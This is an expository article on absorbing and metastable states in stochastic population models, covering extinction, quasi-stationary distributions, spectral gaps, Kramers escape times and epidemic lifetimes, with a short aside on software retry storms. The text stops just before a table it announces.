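# Absorbing States and Long-Lived Metastable States in Stochastic Population Models

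## The difference between a state with no exit and a state that is rarely left

An absorbing state is a state that a random process can enter but never leave. A metastable state is a state, or a group of neighbouring states, that a process settles into quickly and leaves only after a much longer time. Both occur in stochastic models of finite populations, whether of animals, genes, infected people or molecules in a cell. Extinction is the standard example of an absorbing state, because a species that has died out everywhere stays extinct. A cell may produce a protein at a low level for many generations, then switch to a high level, and later switch back, so both levels are metastable. Over a limited time, absorbing and metastable states can look the same because the process stays put in both. However, the rate of exit is exactly zero for an absorbing state and small but positive for a metastable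 one.

### Markov processes and populations

The models are Markov processes, in which the next move depends only on the present state. *Markov Methods*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand on the reliability of safety equipment, shows that such a process is no closer to leaving a state after ten years there than when it arrived. In continuous time, only the exponential distribution has that property. So if the total rate of exit from a state is α, the probability that the process is still there after a time t is e^(−αt), and the average stay is 1/α. Each possible move also has its own transition rate, and the probability of that move over a short interval is roughly the rate multiplied by the length of the interval. To specify a model, one lists the states and the rate of every move between them. An absorbing state is a state with no outgoing moves.

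The simplest such model is a birth-death process. Its state is the number of individuals, i, which rises by one at a birth rate λᵢ and falls by one at a death rate μᵢ. In *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*, Méléard and Villemonais (2011) set both rates to zero when i = 0, because an isolated population with no members cannot reproduce. Zero is therefore an absorbing state, and reaching it means extinction.

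Fixation, the takeover of a whole population by one type, also leads to a state with no exit. Suppose a population has a constant size N and every newcomer copies the type of an existing member. A type that has died out can't return, because no members are left to copy. If the state is the number of type-A individuals, 0 and N are therefore both absorbing.

### Why a finite population is certain to reach an absorbing state

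The LibreTexts chapter *Absorbing Markov Chains* illustrates absorption with a man who walks between five street corners, numbered 0 to 4. His home is at 0 and a bar is at 4, and he stays at whichever he reaches first. From each corner in between, he goes left or right with equal probability. Those middle corners are called transient because they are non-absorbing states in a process that can reach an absorbing state from every state. Starting from corner 2, he takes four steps on average to reach home or the bar.

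The walker could go back and forth between the middle corners forever, but the probability of that is zero. From any of them he has a one-half chance of reaching an end within two steps, so the chance that he is still walking is at most 1/2 after two steps, 1/4 after four and 1/1,024 after twenty. The same argument proves that eventual absorption has probability 1 in any model with finitely many states, if each state has some route, however unlikely, to an absorbing state. Some number of steps, m, is enough to complete such a route from any starting point. Let p be the largest probability, over all starting points, of failing to reach an absorbing state in m steps. Since every route has a positive probability, p is below 1. The chance of not having been absorbed is then at most p² after 2m steps and p³ after 3m, so it shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

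This requirement is weak, as an example from Méléard and Villemonais shows. Each individual reproduces at rate 1.1 and dies at rate 1, and the population cannot exceed 100. Births outpace deaths at every size below the ceiling. Yet a population of 100 can still die out through a hundred deaths in a row. The probability of that sequence is about one in 10³², which is enough to make eventual extinction certain.

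The figure does not indicate when extinction will occur, because the population can also drift down by many less direct routes. Once the population has settled, its extinction rate is 5.84 × 10⁻⁵ per unit of time, where one unit is the average life of an individual. Its mean survival time is therefore about 17,000 lifetimes. The relaxation time, which is how long the population takes to settle, is about ten lifetimes.

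Without the ceiling, extinction is no longer certain. At the same birth and death rates, an unlimited population that starts with ten individuals dies out with probability (1/1.1)¹⁰, or about 39%, and otherwise grows for ever. Méléard and Villemonais prove that extinction is also certain in the logistic process, which has no hard ceiling but in which crowding raises each individual's death rate.

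### The stable population in the rate equation

Many scientists first meet population models in the form of a rate equation, which describes the average behaviour of a very large population and leaves random fluctuations out. Assaf and Meerson (2016), in *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations*, compare the two descriptions on a version of the Verhulst model, a standard model of growth with crowding. A population of n individuals has births at a total rate Bn and deaths at a total rate n + Bn²/N, where N sets the scale of the population. Subtracting deaths from births gives the rate equation

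dn/dt = (B − 1)n − Bn²/N.

The right-hand side is zero at two population sizes, n = 0 and n = N(B − 1)/B. With B = 1.5 and N = 300, the second is 100. A population of 10 grows towards 100 and a population of 200 shrinks towards it, so 100 is an attracting fixed point. Zero is a repelling fixed point, since even a tiny population moves away from it. According to the equation, any population that starts above zero ends up at 100 and stays there for ever.

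In the random version, the same population is certain to die out. Demographic noise, the randomness of individual births and deaths, eventually takes it to n = 0, where the birth and death rates are both zero. This state is therefore absorbing in the random process, although it is repelling in the rate equation. It can be both because small populations tend to grow, but a population that reaches zero stays there.

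Chemists know the disagreement as Keizer's paradox. *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) presents it for a molecule that copies itself. Extinction is the only long-run outcome in the random model, while the differential equation predicts a stable population. *Bistability* (2015) attributes the disagreement to taking two limits in opposite orders. In the differential equation, the system size goes to infinity first, which removes the noise, and then time goes to infinity. In the random model, time goes to infinity while the size is still finite. For a real population, which is finite, the differential equation is a good guide over periods much shorter than the escape time, the time the population takes to leave its metastable state.

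A rate equation also cannot show whether an absorbing state exists. Consider two logistic populations with the same pressure from crowding. In the first, individuals reproduce at rate 2 and die of natural causes at rate 1. In the second, they reproduce at rate 1 and die only through competition. Net growth is the same, so the rate equations agree for large populations. But the first population is certain to go extinct, while the second never does, because a lone individual has no competitor and cannot die. *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity* (2021) reports a similar difference between two models of three competing populations. Two of the three populations go extinct in both models, but the third goes extinct in only one. The long-run fate has to be determined from the individual transitions.

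### Two roles for a metastable state

Whether people want to prolong a metastable state or end it depends on the field. In population biology the state is usually desirable, since the population near 100 lasts a long time before it goes extinct. In the study of software failures, "metastable" describes a bad state from which the system eventually recovers.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a state that is rarely left. A server can process 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. A client that gets no answer within nine seconds resends its request, up to three times. In a simulation, the load jumped to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned to normal. The queue was still full 600 seconds later, because the repeated requests kept the server too busy to answer in time, and late answers produced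 more repeats. Engineers call this a retry storm. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites repeated reports that only drastic measures, such as restarting the system, end a live failure of this type. Still, the full queue is not absorbing in the model that Alvaro and colleagues analyse. They proved that it drains with probability one, and found that cutting the incoming load to 8 requests a second brings a quick recovery.

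Their definition of metastability does not depend on which state is desirable. It starts from a set of candidate states, here the empty queue and the full one. For each candidate, one computes the chance that the process, after leaving it, reaches another candidate before returning. For every other state, one computes the chance that the process reaches any candidate before returning. The candidates are metastable if the largest of the first chances, multiplied by the number of states, is far smaller than the smallest of the second. "Far smaller" has no exact cut-off, so metastability is a matter of degree, whereas a state in a given model is either absorbing or not. An earlier mathematical paper, *Metastability and small eigenvalues in Markov chains*, calls a precise definition "a rather tricky business" and bases its own on the same separation between a short time scale and a long one.

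Assaf and Meerson show that the way a system enters a bad state need not indicate whether it can leave. They consider populations that grow poorly when sparse, so that one that drops below a threshold keeps shrinking until it is extinct. They also consider a gene whose protein promotes its own production, so that a cell has either a low or a high level of the protein and occasionally switches from one to the other. Extinction is an absorbing state, but the cell can switch back. The general expression for the mean escape time is the same for both, because the calculation depends on the passage over the threshold and not on what lies beyond it. A long record of how often such systems fail would therefore not show whether a failed one can recover.

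### A two-state example

The smallest model that contains both cases has one good state and one failed state. Each can stand for a group of states, because the time to leave a metastable group is also exponentially distributed. *Quasi-stationary distributions of non-absorbing Markov chains* (2024) explains this using quasi-stationary distributions, which describe a process that has not yet escaped. Suppose the good state fails at rate a = 0.01 per year, or once a century on average, and the failed state recovers at rate r. The chance that a failed system recovers within T years is 1 − e^(−rT).

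In the long run, moves from good to failed must balance moves back, so the share of time in the good state times a equals the share in the failed state times r. Since the two shares add to one, the failed share is a/(a + r).

| Recovery rate r, per year | Recovery within 100 years | Recovery within 10,000 years | Recovery within 100,000 years | Long-run share of time failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
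| 0.01 | 63% | almost certain | almost certain | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 63% | 99.995% | 99% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 99.99% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Whether the difference between these states matters depends on the time horizon of interest. Over a century, a recovery rate of 0.0001 per year is nearly equivalent to a rate of zero. Over 100,000 years, it makes recovery almost certain, while a rate of zero still makes recovery impossible.

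Observing systems only once, after 100 years, hardly distinguishes a failed state with no exit from one that is rarely left. Starting from the good state, the chance of being in the failed state at time t is a/(a + r) × (1 − e^(−(a + r)t)). At 100 years this is 62.9% with r = 0.0001 and 63.2% with r = 0. Among 1,000 such systems, about 629 would be in the failed state in the first case and 632 in the second, a difference well within chance variation.

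Even over a short horizon, though, the distinction matters to anyone who can intervene. If an intervention speeds up recovery a thousandfold, the rate of 0.0001 becomes 0.1, and the chance of recovery within a century rises from 1% to 99.995%. The same speedup has no effect on an absorbing state, because its recovery rate is zero. Recovery is then possible only by adding a transition that the model did not contain.

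### "Absorbing" describes a model

Engineers sometimes create absorbing states on purpose. To calculate the average time to a first system failure, Lundteigen and Rausand tell their students to delete the repair transitions out of the failed states, which makes those states absorbing. The real system can still be repaired after it fails, but the calculation only covers the time until the first failure. Their example is a safety system with three channels that works as long as at least two of them do. Each channel fails once in 2,000 hours on average and takes about ten hours to repair, and one failure in ten knocks out all three together. Their formula gives a mean time to the first system failure of about 16,000 hours, or 1.8 years.

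In models of retry storms, an assumption about client behaviour can determine whether the overloaded state has an exit, even if nobody intended it to. Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated clients that repeat unanswered requests indefinitely, an acknowledged simplification, and after a large enough surge the backlog grew without bound. Alvaro and colleagues let clients give up after a set number of attempts, and in their model every backlog eventually clears. Someone who took the first simulation literally would conclude that the system never recovers by itself.

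A rate of exactly zero may not exist in the real world, a problem physicists have met in the laboratory. Directed percolation is a standard model of spreading, with a wet phase in which activity continues and a dry, absorbing state in which it has stopped. For years, experiments failed to confirm its predictions convincingly. *On possible experimental realizations of directed percolation* lists the absorbing state among the suspect assumptions, because in real systems "a perfect non-fluctuating state cannot be realized". *Non-equilibrium effective field theory for absorbing state phase transitions* (2016) also attributes the trouble physicists had in finding suitable experiments to the difficulty of realizing such a state.

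Extinction is a better candidate for a state with an exit rate of exactly zero, but this also assumes that no immigrants arrive. Méléard and Villemonais call the empty state a trap for an isolated population, "namely without immigration". If one breeding pair arrived every thousand years on average, the empty state would have an exit rate of 0.001 a year and would no longer be absorbing.

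## How a population certain to die out can look stable

The random Verhulst population is certain to die out, but it can stay near a stable size for a very long time before it does. An ordinary equilibrium distribution does not describe that period because, as Barbour and Pollett note in *Total variation approximation for quasi-equilibrium distributions* (2010), it assigns probability 1 to extinction. Mathematicians instead study the sizes of only those populations that have not yet died out. If the distribution of those sizes no longer changes over time, it is a quasi-stationary distribution.

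Pollett's *Quasi-stationary distributions* introduces the idea with an observer who knows that a species still lives in some of n patches of habitat, but not in how many. Let pᵢ(t) be the probability that it occupies exactly i patches at time t. The observer has ruled out i = 0, so the relevant probability is pᵢ(t)/(1 − p₀(t)). Dividing by 1 − p₀(t), the chance of survival so far, makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. Probabilities uᵢ form a quasi-stationary distribution if, whenever the observer's probabilities equal them at one time, they equal them at every later time.

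Pollett traces the idea of a quasi-stationary distribution to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who wrote in 1931 that gene frequencies in a finite population drift until some genes take over or disappear, but that the frequencies of the others should approach a definite distribution. Akiva Yaglom proved the first theorem of this kind in 1947. It concerns branching processes, in which each individual independently leaves a random number of offspring. If the average number is below one, the population is certain to die out, but the distribution of its size, given that it has survived so far, approaches a fixed one. The statistician M. S. Bartlett wrote in 1957 of beetle populations whose extinction might be "so long delayed as to be negligible", and in 1960 coined the term "quasi-stationary distribution". Darroch and Seneta worked out the theory for finite Markov chains in 1965.

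### Finding the distribution

A three-state chain is enough to show the method. State 0 is extinction, state 1 is a depleted population and state 2 is a healthy one. From state 1, the process moves to state 0 at rate 1 and to state 2 at rate 10. From state 2, it moves to state 1 at rate 2.

The first step is to remove state 0 and write the transition rates among the remaining states as a matrix. Each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving the corresponding state, including moves to 0.

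| From | To 1 | To 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |

The second row adds up to zero because the process cannot go straight from 2 to 0. The first adds up to −1, because probability leaks out of state 1 into extinction at rate 1. Reading down the columns gives the rates at which the two probabilities change:

dp₁/dt = −11p₁ + 2p₂

dp₂/dt = 10p₁ − 2p₂

Their total shrinks as more populations die out. For the distribution among the survivors to stay the same, both probabilities must shrink at the same proportional rate, θ. The task is therefore to find u₁ and u₂ such that

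−11u₁ + 2u₂ = −θu₁

10u₁ − 2u₂ = −θu₂

If multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix only rescales the row, the row is a left eigenvector of the matrix, and the scaling factor, here −θ, is its eigenvalue. Méléard and Villemonais prove that, under mild conditions, a probability distribution is quasi-stationary exactly when it satisfies an eigenvector equation of this form.

Eliminating u₁ and u₂ leaves θ² − 13θ + 2 = 0, whose solutions are 0.156 and 12.84. For θ = 0.156, the eigenvector, scaled so that its entries add up to one, is (0.156, 0.844), so about 16% of surviving populations are depleted and 84% are healthy. For θ = 12.84, u₂ is −0.92 times u₁, so they have opposite signs and cannot both be probabilities.

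The same outcome occurs in any finite chain that can get from every surviving state to every other. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the matrix of such a chain has only one left eigenvector with all positive entries, up to scaling. This leading eigenvector belongs to the eigenvalue closest to zero. Darroch and Seneta showed that the chain has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution, and that the distribution among survivors approaches it from any starting state. Mathematicians call this the Yaglom limit.

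According to Pollett, a birth-death process with no upper limit on population size may have no quasi-stationary distribution, exactly one, or a family of them.

### The exponential law

If the process starts in the quasi-stationary distribution, both probabilities shrink in proportion to e^(−θt). Their sum, the chance of surviving to time t, is therefore exactly e^(−θt). The decay rate is θ, and the mean lifetime is 1/θ, about 6.4 time units in the example.

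Méléard and Villemonais derive the same law without matrices. Let S(t) be the chance that a process started from the quasi-stationary distribution survives to time t. If it survives, it still has the same distribution over states, so its chance of surviving a further time s is S(s). Therefore S(t + s) = S(t)S(s). Among functions that start at one and fall to zero, only exponentials satisfy this equation.

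The decay rate can be checked against the flow of probability into state 0. Extinction can come only from state 1, where its rate is 1, and a surviving population is in state 1 with probability 0.156, so the flow is 0.156 × 1, which equals the decay rate. The two must be equal because adding the equations for u₁ and u₂ cancels the moves between states 1 and 2 and leaves u₁ = θ. The mean lifetime also agrees with a direct calculation, which gives 6 time units from state 1 and 6.5 from state 2. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two states, 0.156 and 0.844, gives 6.4.

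Bianchi and Gaudillière (2011), in *Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures*, apply the same construction to states that a process can re-enter. They choose a region of states and treat the first exit from it as the end of the process. One of their examples is freezing fog, whose droplets stay liquid until they strike the ground or a tree and turn to ice. The average exit rate over the quasi-stationary distribution again equals the decay rate. The calculation uses only the rates within the region and out of it, so the decay rate is the same whether or not the process can return.

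### Why the gap between eigenvalues matters

A finite chain can have a quasi-stationary distribution without having a long-lived state. To be metastable, it must settle into that distribution much faster than it dies out, which can be checked from the second eigenvalue.

In the three-state chain, any starting distribution is a mixture of the two eigenvectors. The second, proportional to (1, −0.92), represents too much probability in one state and too little in the other. This imbalance shrinks at rate 12.84, while the total probability of survival shrinks at rate 0.156. Relative to the survival probability, the imbalance therefore shrinks at the difference between the two rates, 12.69. This difference is the spectral gap, and its reciprocal, 0.08 time units, is the relaxation time. The mean lifetime is 6.4 time units, so the process settles about 80 times faster than it dies out.

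The population with a ceiling of 100 and a birth rate of 1.1 also passes this test. Méléard and Villemonais computed a gap of 0.103, far above its decay rate of 5.84 × 10⁻⁵. When they lowered the birth rate to 0.9, below the death rate of 1, the gap barely changed, to 0.102, but the decay rate rose to 0.100. A typical population with this lower birth rate is extinct by the time the distribution has settled. It still has a quasi-stationary distribution, concentrated at small sizes, but that distribution describes only a few late survivors. Yaglom's original theorem also concerned populations that shrink on average from the start.

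The shape of the quasi-stationary distribution may not show whether a population is likely to survive long enough to approach it. In another of their examples, a population's size varies randomly between 1 and a maximum, and a catastrophe can wipe the population out at a rate that doesn't depend on its size. The quasi-stationary distribution is uniform over these sizes, whatever the catastrophe rate. If the distribution of sizes among surviving populations approaches uniform at rate 0.098 and catastrophes occur at rate 0.5, a population has about a 3 in 10 million chance of surviving until that distribution is close to uniform.

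#### The voter model

A larger population takes longer to die out, but size alone does not make it look stable, as the voter model shows. Each of N voters holds opinion A or B, and any voter can influence any other. When two voters who disagree interact, one adopts the other's opinion, and each is equally likely to switch. If n voters hold opinion A, then n rises by one at rate n(N − n)/2N and falls by one at the same rate. Consensus, at n = 0 or n = N, is absorbing. In genetics, the same mathematics describes neutral drift, in which two variants of a gene compete and neither has an advantage.

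In *Quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic processes with an absorbing state*, Dickman and Vidigal found that the quasi-stationary distribution is uniform, with probability 1/(N − 1) for each value from 1 to N − 1. The process can reach consensus only from n = 1 or n = N − 1, in each case at rate (N − 1)/2N. Multiplying this rate by the probability 1/(N − 1) and adding the two ends gives a decay rate of 1/N, so the mean time to consensus is N.

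The second eigenvalue has size 3/N, and its eigenvector, N − 2n, puts too much probability on small n and too little on large n. The first eigenvalue has size 1/N, so the gap is 2/N and the relaxation time is N/2. With three voters, for example, the surviving states are n = 1 and n = 2, and the two eigenvalues have sizes 1/3 and 1. The relaxation time is half the mean lifetime, and this ratio stays the same as N grows because both times are proportional to N.

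The voter model has no force that returns the population to a particular mix. Its rate equation is dn/dt = 0, so on average n neither rises nor falls, and chance alone moves it until it hits one end. Assaf and Meerson, in *Spectral theory of metastability and extinction in birth-death systems*, analysed a population that does have such a force, in which particles annihilate in pairs and one particle occasionally turns into three. The decay rate falls exponentially as the typical number of particles grows, while the other eigenvalues increase in proportion to that number.

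The table compares the four cases. Its last column gives the population's chance of surviving until an initial imbalance shrinks to 5% of its size, assuming the extinction rate equals the decay rate throughout.

| Model | Decay rate | Gap | Relaxation time | Mean lifetime | Survival while settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state chain | 0.156 | 12.69 | 0.08 | 6.4 | 96% |
| Ceiling of 100, birth rate 1.1 | 0.0000584 | 0.103 | 9.7 | 17,000 | 99.8% |
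| Ceiling of 100, birth rate 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.102 | 9.8 | 10 | 5% |
| Voter model, 100 voters | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 | 100 | 22% |

#### What the gap leaves out

The starting size also affects how many populations survive to reach the settled state. Méléard and Villemonais followed the population with birth rate 1.1 until its distribution was within 0.05 of the quasi-stationary distribution. Starting from 100 individuals, this happened almost at once. About 61% of populations starting from ten individuals were still alive by then, and about 9% of those starting from one. These figures match the chance that a small founding group avoids dying out early, which is 1 − (1/1.1)¹⁰ for ten founders and 1 − 1/1.1 for one. Once reached, the settled state is equally durable in all three cases.

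The gap also gives only the eventual speed of settling. Diaconis and Miclo (2014), in *On quantitative convergence to quasi-stationarity*, proved an upper limit on the distance from the quasi-stationary distribution. This limit shrinks at the rate of the gap, but it is multiplied by a factor that can be large. In one of their examples, a random walk moves on the positions 0 to N and ends at 0. For N = 100, the relaxation time is about 1,000 time units and the mean lifetime about 8,000, but the upper limit becomes useful only after about 12,000. The true settling time may be shorter. Such factors matter much less when the gap and the decay rate are far apart, but when they are close, neither is enough to predict what an observer will see.

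Barbour and Pollett describe metastability as a window of time that starts once the initial state has little effect on the process and ends well before the mean time to extinction. During this window, the quasi-stationary distribution describes the process well even if extinct populations are included, because very few have died out. If the process takes about as long to settle as to go extinct, there is no such window.

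Populations with several types can have more than one quasi-stationary distribution, depending on which event counts as extinction. Méléard and Villemonais simulated three competing types with growth rates of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. If extinction means the loss of any one type, the distribution describes coexistence. If it means the loss of all three, the distribution contains only the fastest-growing type, because a population that survives for a very long time has almost certainly lost the other two. Tracking only whether the population survives would miss those earlier losses, which are irreversible in the model.

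### Old populations and missing warnings

The exponential law implies that an old population is no closer to extinction than a young one that has already settled. With a birth rate of 1.1 and a ceiling of 100, a settled population has a 94% chance of lasting another 1,000 lifetimes of an individual. If it survives for 100,000 lifetimes, its chance of lasting another 1,000 is still 94%. Survival times also vary widely. The mean is about 17,000 individual lifetimes, but half of such populations die out within 11,900, and one in twenty within 880.

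Méléard and Villemonais relate this to mortality plateaus. Demographers traditionally assumed that the death rate rises exponentially with age, but in 1939 Greenwood and Irwin observed that in some cases it levels off. A Markov model of an individual's vitality, with death at zero, produces such a plateau because the death rate among survivors approaches the decay rate, whatever the initial vitality. The extinction rate in the three-state chain also levels off. It rises from 0 if the chain starts in state 2 and falls from 1 if it starts in state 1, and after half a time unit both rates are within about 1% of 0.156.

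For the same reason, a long record may contain no warning of collapse. As long as a settled population survives, its average size and the spread of its fluctuations have no trend. Barbour and Pollett attribute its extinction to an "exceptional" event, such as an unusually long run of deaths. In a metastable population, the final decline is short compared with the lifetime, so a record that stops before the decline gives no sign that extinction is near.

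The law applies to an observer who knows only that the population is alive. An observer who also knows its current state can judge the risk better. In the three-state chain, the extinction rate is 1 in state 1 and zero in state 2, so a move to state 1 raises the immediate risk of extinction. Such a move is still a poor predictor, because ten out of eleven visits to state 1 end in a return to state 2. The absence of a trend also depends on constant birth and death rates. If the habitat deteriorates, the decay rate changes, and the change may be visible in the record.

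### Computing the distribution for large models

For a few hundred states, standard software finds the eigenvectors directly. Birth-death processes allow a quicker method, because each state exchanges probability only with its neighbours. Dickman and Vidigal guess the probability of state 1 and use the balance equations to calculate the probability of state 2, then state 3, and so on. If the probabilities don't sum to one, they divide the guess by the total and repeat. For models with more than one variable, they repeatedly correct a trial distribution instead. In large systems, this method was at least a thousand times faster than following the probabilities through time.

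Another way to find the quasi-stationary distribution, which goes back to Bartlett, is to restart the process as soon as it reaches zero, in a surviving state chosen at random from a fixed distribution. This "returned process" never ends, so it has an ordinary equilibrium. In the three-state chain, if every restart is in state 1, the equilibrium probability of state 1 is 0.1667. Using that equilibrium as the new restart distribution gives 0.1558, and one more round gives 0.1557, which is correct to four decimal places. Barbour and Pollett proved that these rounds converge to the quasi-stationary distribution under conditions that a long-lived population typically meets. They add that, for such a population, almost any restart distribution gives a good approximation in the first round.

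A simpler approximation is to block the moves into the absorbing states and leave every other rate unchanged. The three-state chain then spends 16.7% of its time in state 1, close to the true 15.6%. *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Zhou and Qian, 2011) uses this approximation to study competing strategies before one of them takes over. Bianchi and Gaudillière prove that the approximate and true distributions are close whenever the mean exit time is long compared with the relaxation time of the blocked process. The approximation fails for the voter model. With 100 voters, it gives n = 1 a probability of almost 10%, but the correct value is about 1%.

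Models with too many states for any of these calculations can be simulated instead. Running many independent copies and keeping the survivors is wasteful because all the copies eventually die out. At a decay rate of 0.1, only about one settled population in 22,000 lasts another 100 time units. Méléard and Villemonais describe a particle method, called a Fleming–Viot system, that keeps the number of copies constant. It runs many copies side by side, and when one reaches zero, it restarts that copy from the current state of another chosen at random. As the number of copies grows, their distribution at any given time approaches the distribution among populations that have survived until then.

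Since the flow into zero equals the decay rate θ, the number of restarts per copy per unit of time estimates θ. At a decay rate of 5.84 × 10⁻⁵, a thousand settled copies produce a restart about every 17 time units, which is often enough to count. In larger metastable populations, where the decay rate can be exponentially small, restarts become too rare to count, and researchers need formulas instead.

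## Calculating how long a state lasts

Those formulas come from a problem the physicist Hendrik Kramers studied in 1940, in which a single particle sits in a well and is shaken by random shocks. Most shocks only move the particle around near the bottom, but once in a long while a run of shocks in the same direction carries it over the rim and into the next well.

### Escape from a well

Let V(x), the potential, be the height of the landscape at position x. The particle slides downhill at a speed equal to the slope, and noise of strength D pushes it about:

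dx = −V′(x) dt + √(2D) dW,

where dW is the random kick received in the short time dt. The well has its bottom at a, the barrier has its top at b, and ΔV is the height between them. If the noise is weak, the mean time to reach the bottom of the next well is approximately

2π/√(V″(a)|V″(b)|) · exp(ΔV/D).

The second derivatives V″(a) and V″(b) measure how sharply the landscape curves at the bottom and at the top.

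The formula comes from multiplying two areas and dividing by D. The first is the area under e^(−V/D) across the well, where the particle spends its time, and the second is the area under e^(V/D) across the barrier, which is hard for it to cross. With weak noise, both curves are narrow bells. The bell at the bottom of the well has area √(2πD/V″(a)) · e^(−V(a)/D), and the bell at the top of the barrier has area √(2πD/|V″(b)|) · e^(V(b)/D). Multiplying the square roots gives a factor of D, which the division cancels, so the noise strength D appears only in the exponent.

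That exponent affects the mean time far more than the other factors do. For the landscape V = x⁴/4 − x²/2, the wells lie at x = −1 and x = 1, and the barrier between them peaks at x = 0 with a height of 1/4. The curvature has magnitude 2 at the wells and 1 at the peak, so the mean time is 4.44 · exp(0.25/D). This is about 660 time units at D = 0.05. Halving D raises it to 98,000, and halving D again raises it to over two billion.

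The curvatures matter much less. Quadrupling the curvature at the bottom halves the time, because the particle falls back faster after each failed climb and so makes more attempts. A flatter top lengthens the time, because the particle wanders there longer before falling to one side.

A particle takes half as long on average to reach the top of the barrier between two wells as it does to settle in the next well. Bouchet and Reygner (2021), in *Path integral derivation and numerical computation of large deviation prefactors*, explain that the slope at the top is zero, so the particle has about an even chance of falling back. If it takes a time T on average to reach the top and has to start again after half of its visits there, the expected total is T + T/2 + T/4 + …, or 2T. In the example with D = 0.05, the particle first reaches the top after about 330 time units and settles in the other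 well after about 660. The factor of two is negligible beside the exponential, but it can explain why two correct calculations of an "escape time" disagree.

Chemists knew the exponential part as Arrhenius' law, which describes how reaction rates depend on temperature. The Eyring–Kramers formula includes the prefactor, the factor that multiplies the exponential. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (Bouchet and Reygner, 2015) gives the formula for a landscape with many dimensions, where the particle crosses at a saddle, the lowest pass between two valleys. The prefactor then depends on the curvatures in every direction, because a narrow pass is harder to find than a wide one. Bovier, Eckhoff, Gayrard and Klein gave the first mathematical proof.

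All of this assumes that friction is strong enough for the particle to have no momentum. The formula for a particle with inertia took much longer to prove, and Lee, Ramil and Seo (2025) did so in *Eyring-Kramers law for the underdamped Langevin process*. Inertia changes the prefactor but not the height of the barrier.

### Population size in place of noise

A population's birth and death rates define its landscape. The simplest example is the population with a ceiling of 100, in which individuals reproduce at rate 1.1 and die at rate 1. At every size below the ceiling, the next event is 1.1 times as likely to be a birth as a death. Multiplying this ratio over 100 steps gives 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, which accounts for most of the mean survival time of 17,000. Doubling the ceiling to 200 doubles the number of factors, which squares the product to 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

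In most models the ratio varies with population size. Suppose that the last individual cannot die, so that the population settles into a true equilibrium. Moves from n to n + 1 must then be as frequent as moves back, so if πₙ is the probability of size n,

πₙλₙ = πₙ₊₁μₙ₊₁.

Going up one step therefore multiplies the probability by λₙ/μₙ₊₁, and comparing two distant sizes means multiplying many such ratios. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Doering, Sargsyan and Sander (2005), in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, consider rates that depend on the population's relative size x = n/N, apart from an overall factor of N. The sum then has N terms for each unit of x, and for large N it is close to N times an integral. Apart from slowly varying factors, the probability of relative size x is proportional to exp(−NΦ(x)), where

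Φ(x) = ∫ ln(death rate/birth rate) dx.

A particle in a potential has an equilibrium density proportional to exp(−V/D), so Φ corresponds to the potential V and 1/N to the noise strength D. The slope of Φ is negative where births outpace deaths and positive where deaths outpace births, so Φ decreases towards the stable size from both sides. The barrier is the increase in Φ that the population must overcome to escape, and the lifetime grows as exp(N × barrier).

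This is why a modest increase in population size lengthens a state's lifetime so much. Demographic noise averages out as N grows, much as cooling weakens the random forces on a particle. If a population of 100 has a barrier of 0.1, the exponential factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. For a population of 200 with the same barrier, it is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million.

The potential is an approximation for large N, but the mean extinction time of any birth-death process with a largest possible size also has an exact solution. Let Tₙ be the mean time the population takes to fall from n to n − 1. Doering and colleagues' equations amount to

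μₙTₙ = 1 + λₙTₙ₊₁.

At the largest size there are no births, so the mean time to drop by one is one over the death rate. Working downwards gives the mean time for every other step, and summing T₁ through Tₙ gives the mean extinction time from size n. A computer can do this almost instantly for a population of a few hundred, which makes it easy to check the large-N formulas.

### Two routes to extinction

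How far the population must move against the deterministic drift to go extinct depends on how the rate equation behaves near zero. In *Extinction of metastable stochastic populations*, Assaf and Meerson (2009) distinguish two routes to extinction, which they call scenarios A and B.

In route A, the absorbing state is a repelling fixed point of the rate equation. Small populations tend to grow, so the landscape slopes up from the stable size to zero. To go extinct, the population must fall by chance to the last individual and then to zero, despite a tendency to recover at every step. The Verhulst population and most simple epidemic models belong here. So does fixation when the rate equation has a stable mixture of two types, although there is then an absorbing state at each end.

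In route B, the absorbing state is attracting. Below some threshold, deaths outpace births and the population tends to shrink. The top of the barrier is at this threshold, so random fluctuations only need to bring the population down that far. The excess of deaths over births then takes it to zero.

The two routes also have different prefactors. In route B the barrier has a rounded top, like the one Kramers' particle crosses, and about √N population sizes lie close enough to the top to affect the prefactor. In route A the landscape rises all the way to zero and drops off there, so only the last few sizes before zero affect the prefactor, however large N is. As a result, the prefactor shrinks as 1/√N in route A but does not depend on N in route B. The route A prefactor also depends on the birth and death rates of very small populations, which are hard to measure because such populations are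 rarely seen.

### Route A: the end of an epidemic

The simplest epidemic model has N people, each either infected or susceptible. An infected person recovers at rate 1 and can then catch the disease again. With n people infected, new infections occur at a total rate Rn(1 − n/N), where the reproduction number R is the number of people one case infects when nearly everyone else is susceptible. The absorbing state is zero infections. If R is above 1, the rate equation predicts that a fraction 1 − 1/R of the population stays infected forever.

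The ratio of recoveries to new infections is 1/(R(1 − x)), where x is the infected fraction. Integrating its logarithm from the stable level to zero gives a barrier of ln R − 1 + 1/R.

The prefactor comes from two sums, which correspond to the two areas in Kramers' problem. The sum over the cliff at zero is 1 + 1/R + 1/R² + …, or R/(R − 1). The sum over the settled state is √(2π/N)/(R − 1) times the exponential. Multiplying them gives the mean lifetime of the epidemic, measured in average recovery times:

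√(2π/N) · R/(R − 1)² · exp(N(ln R − 1 + 1/R)).

At R = 2, half the population is infected in the settled state and the barrier is 0.193. The table compares the formula with the exact solution.
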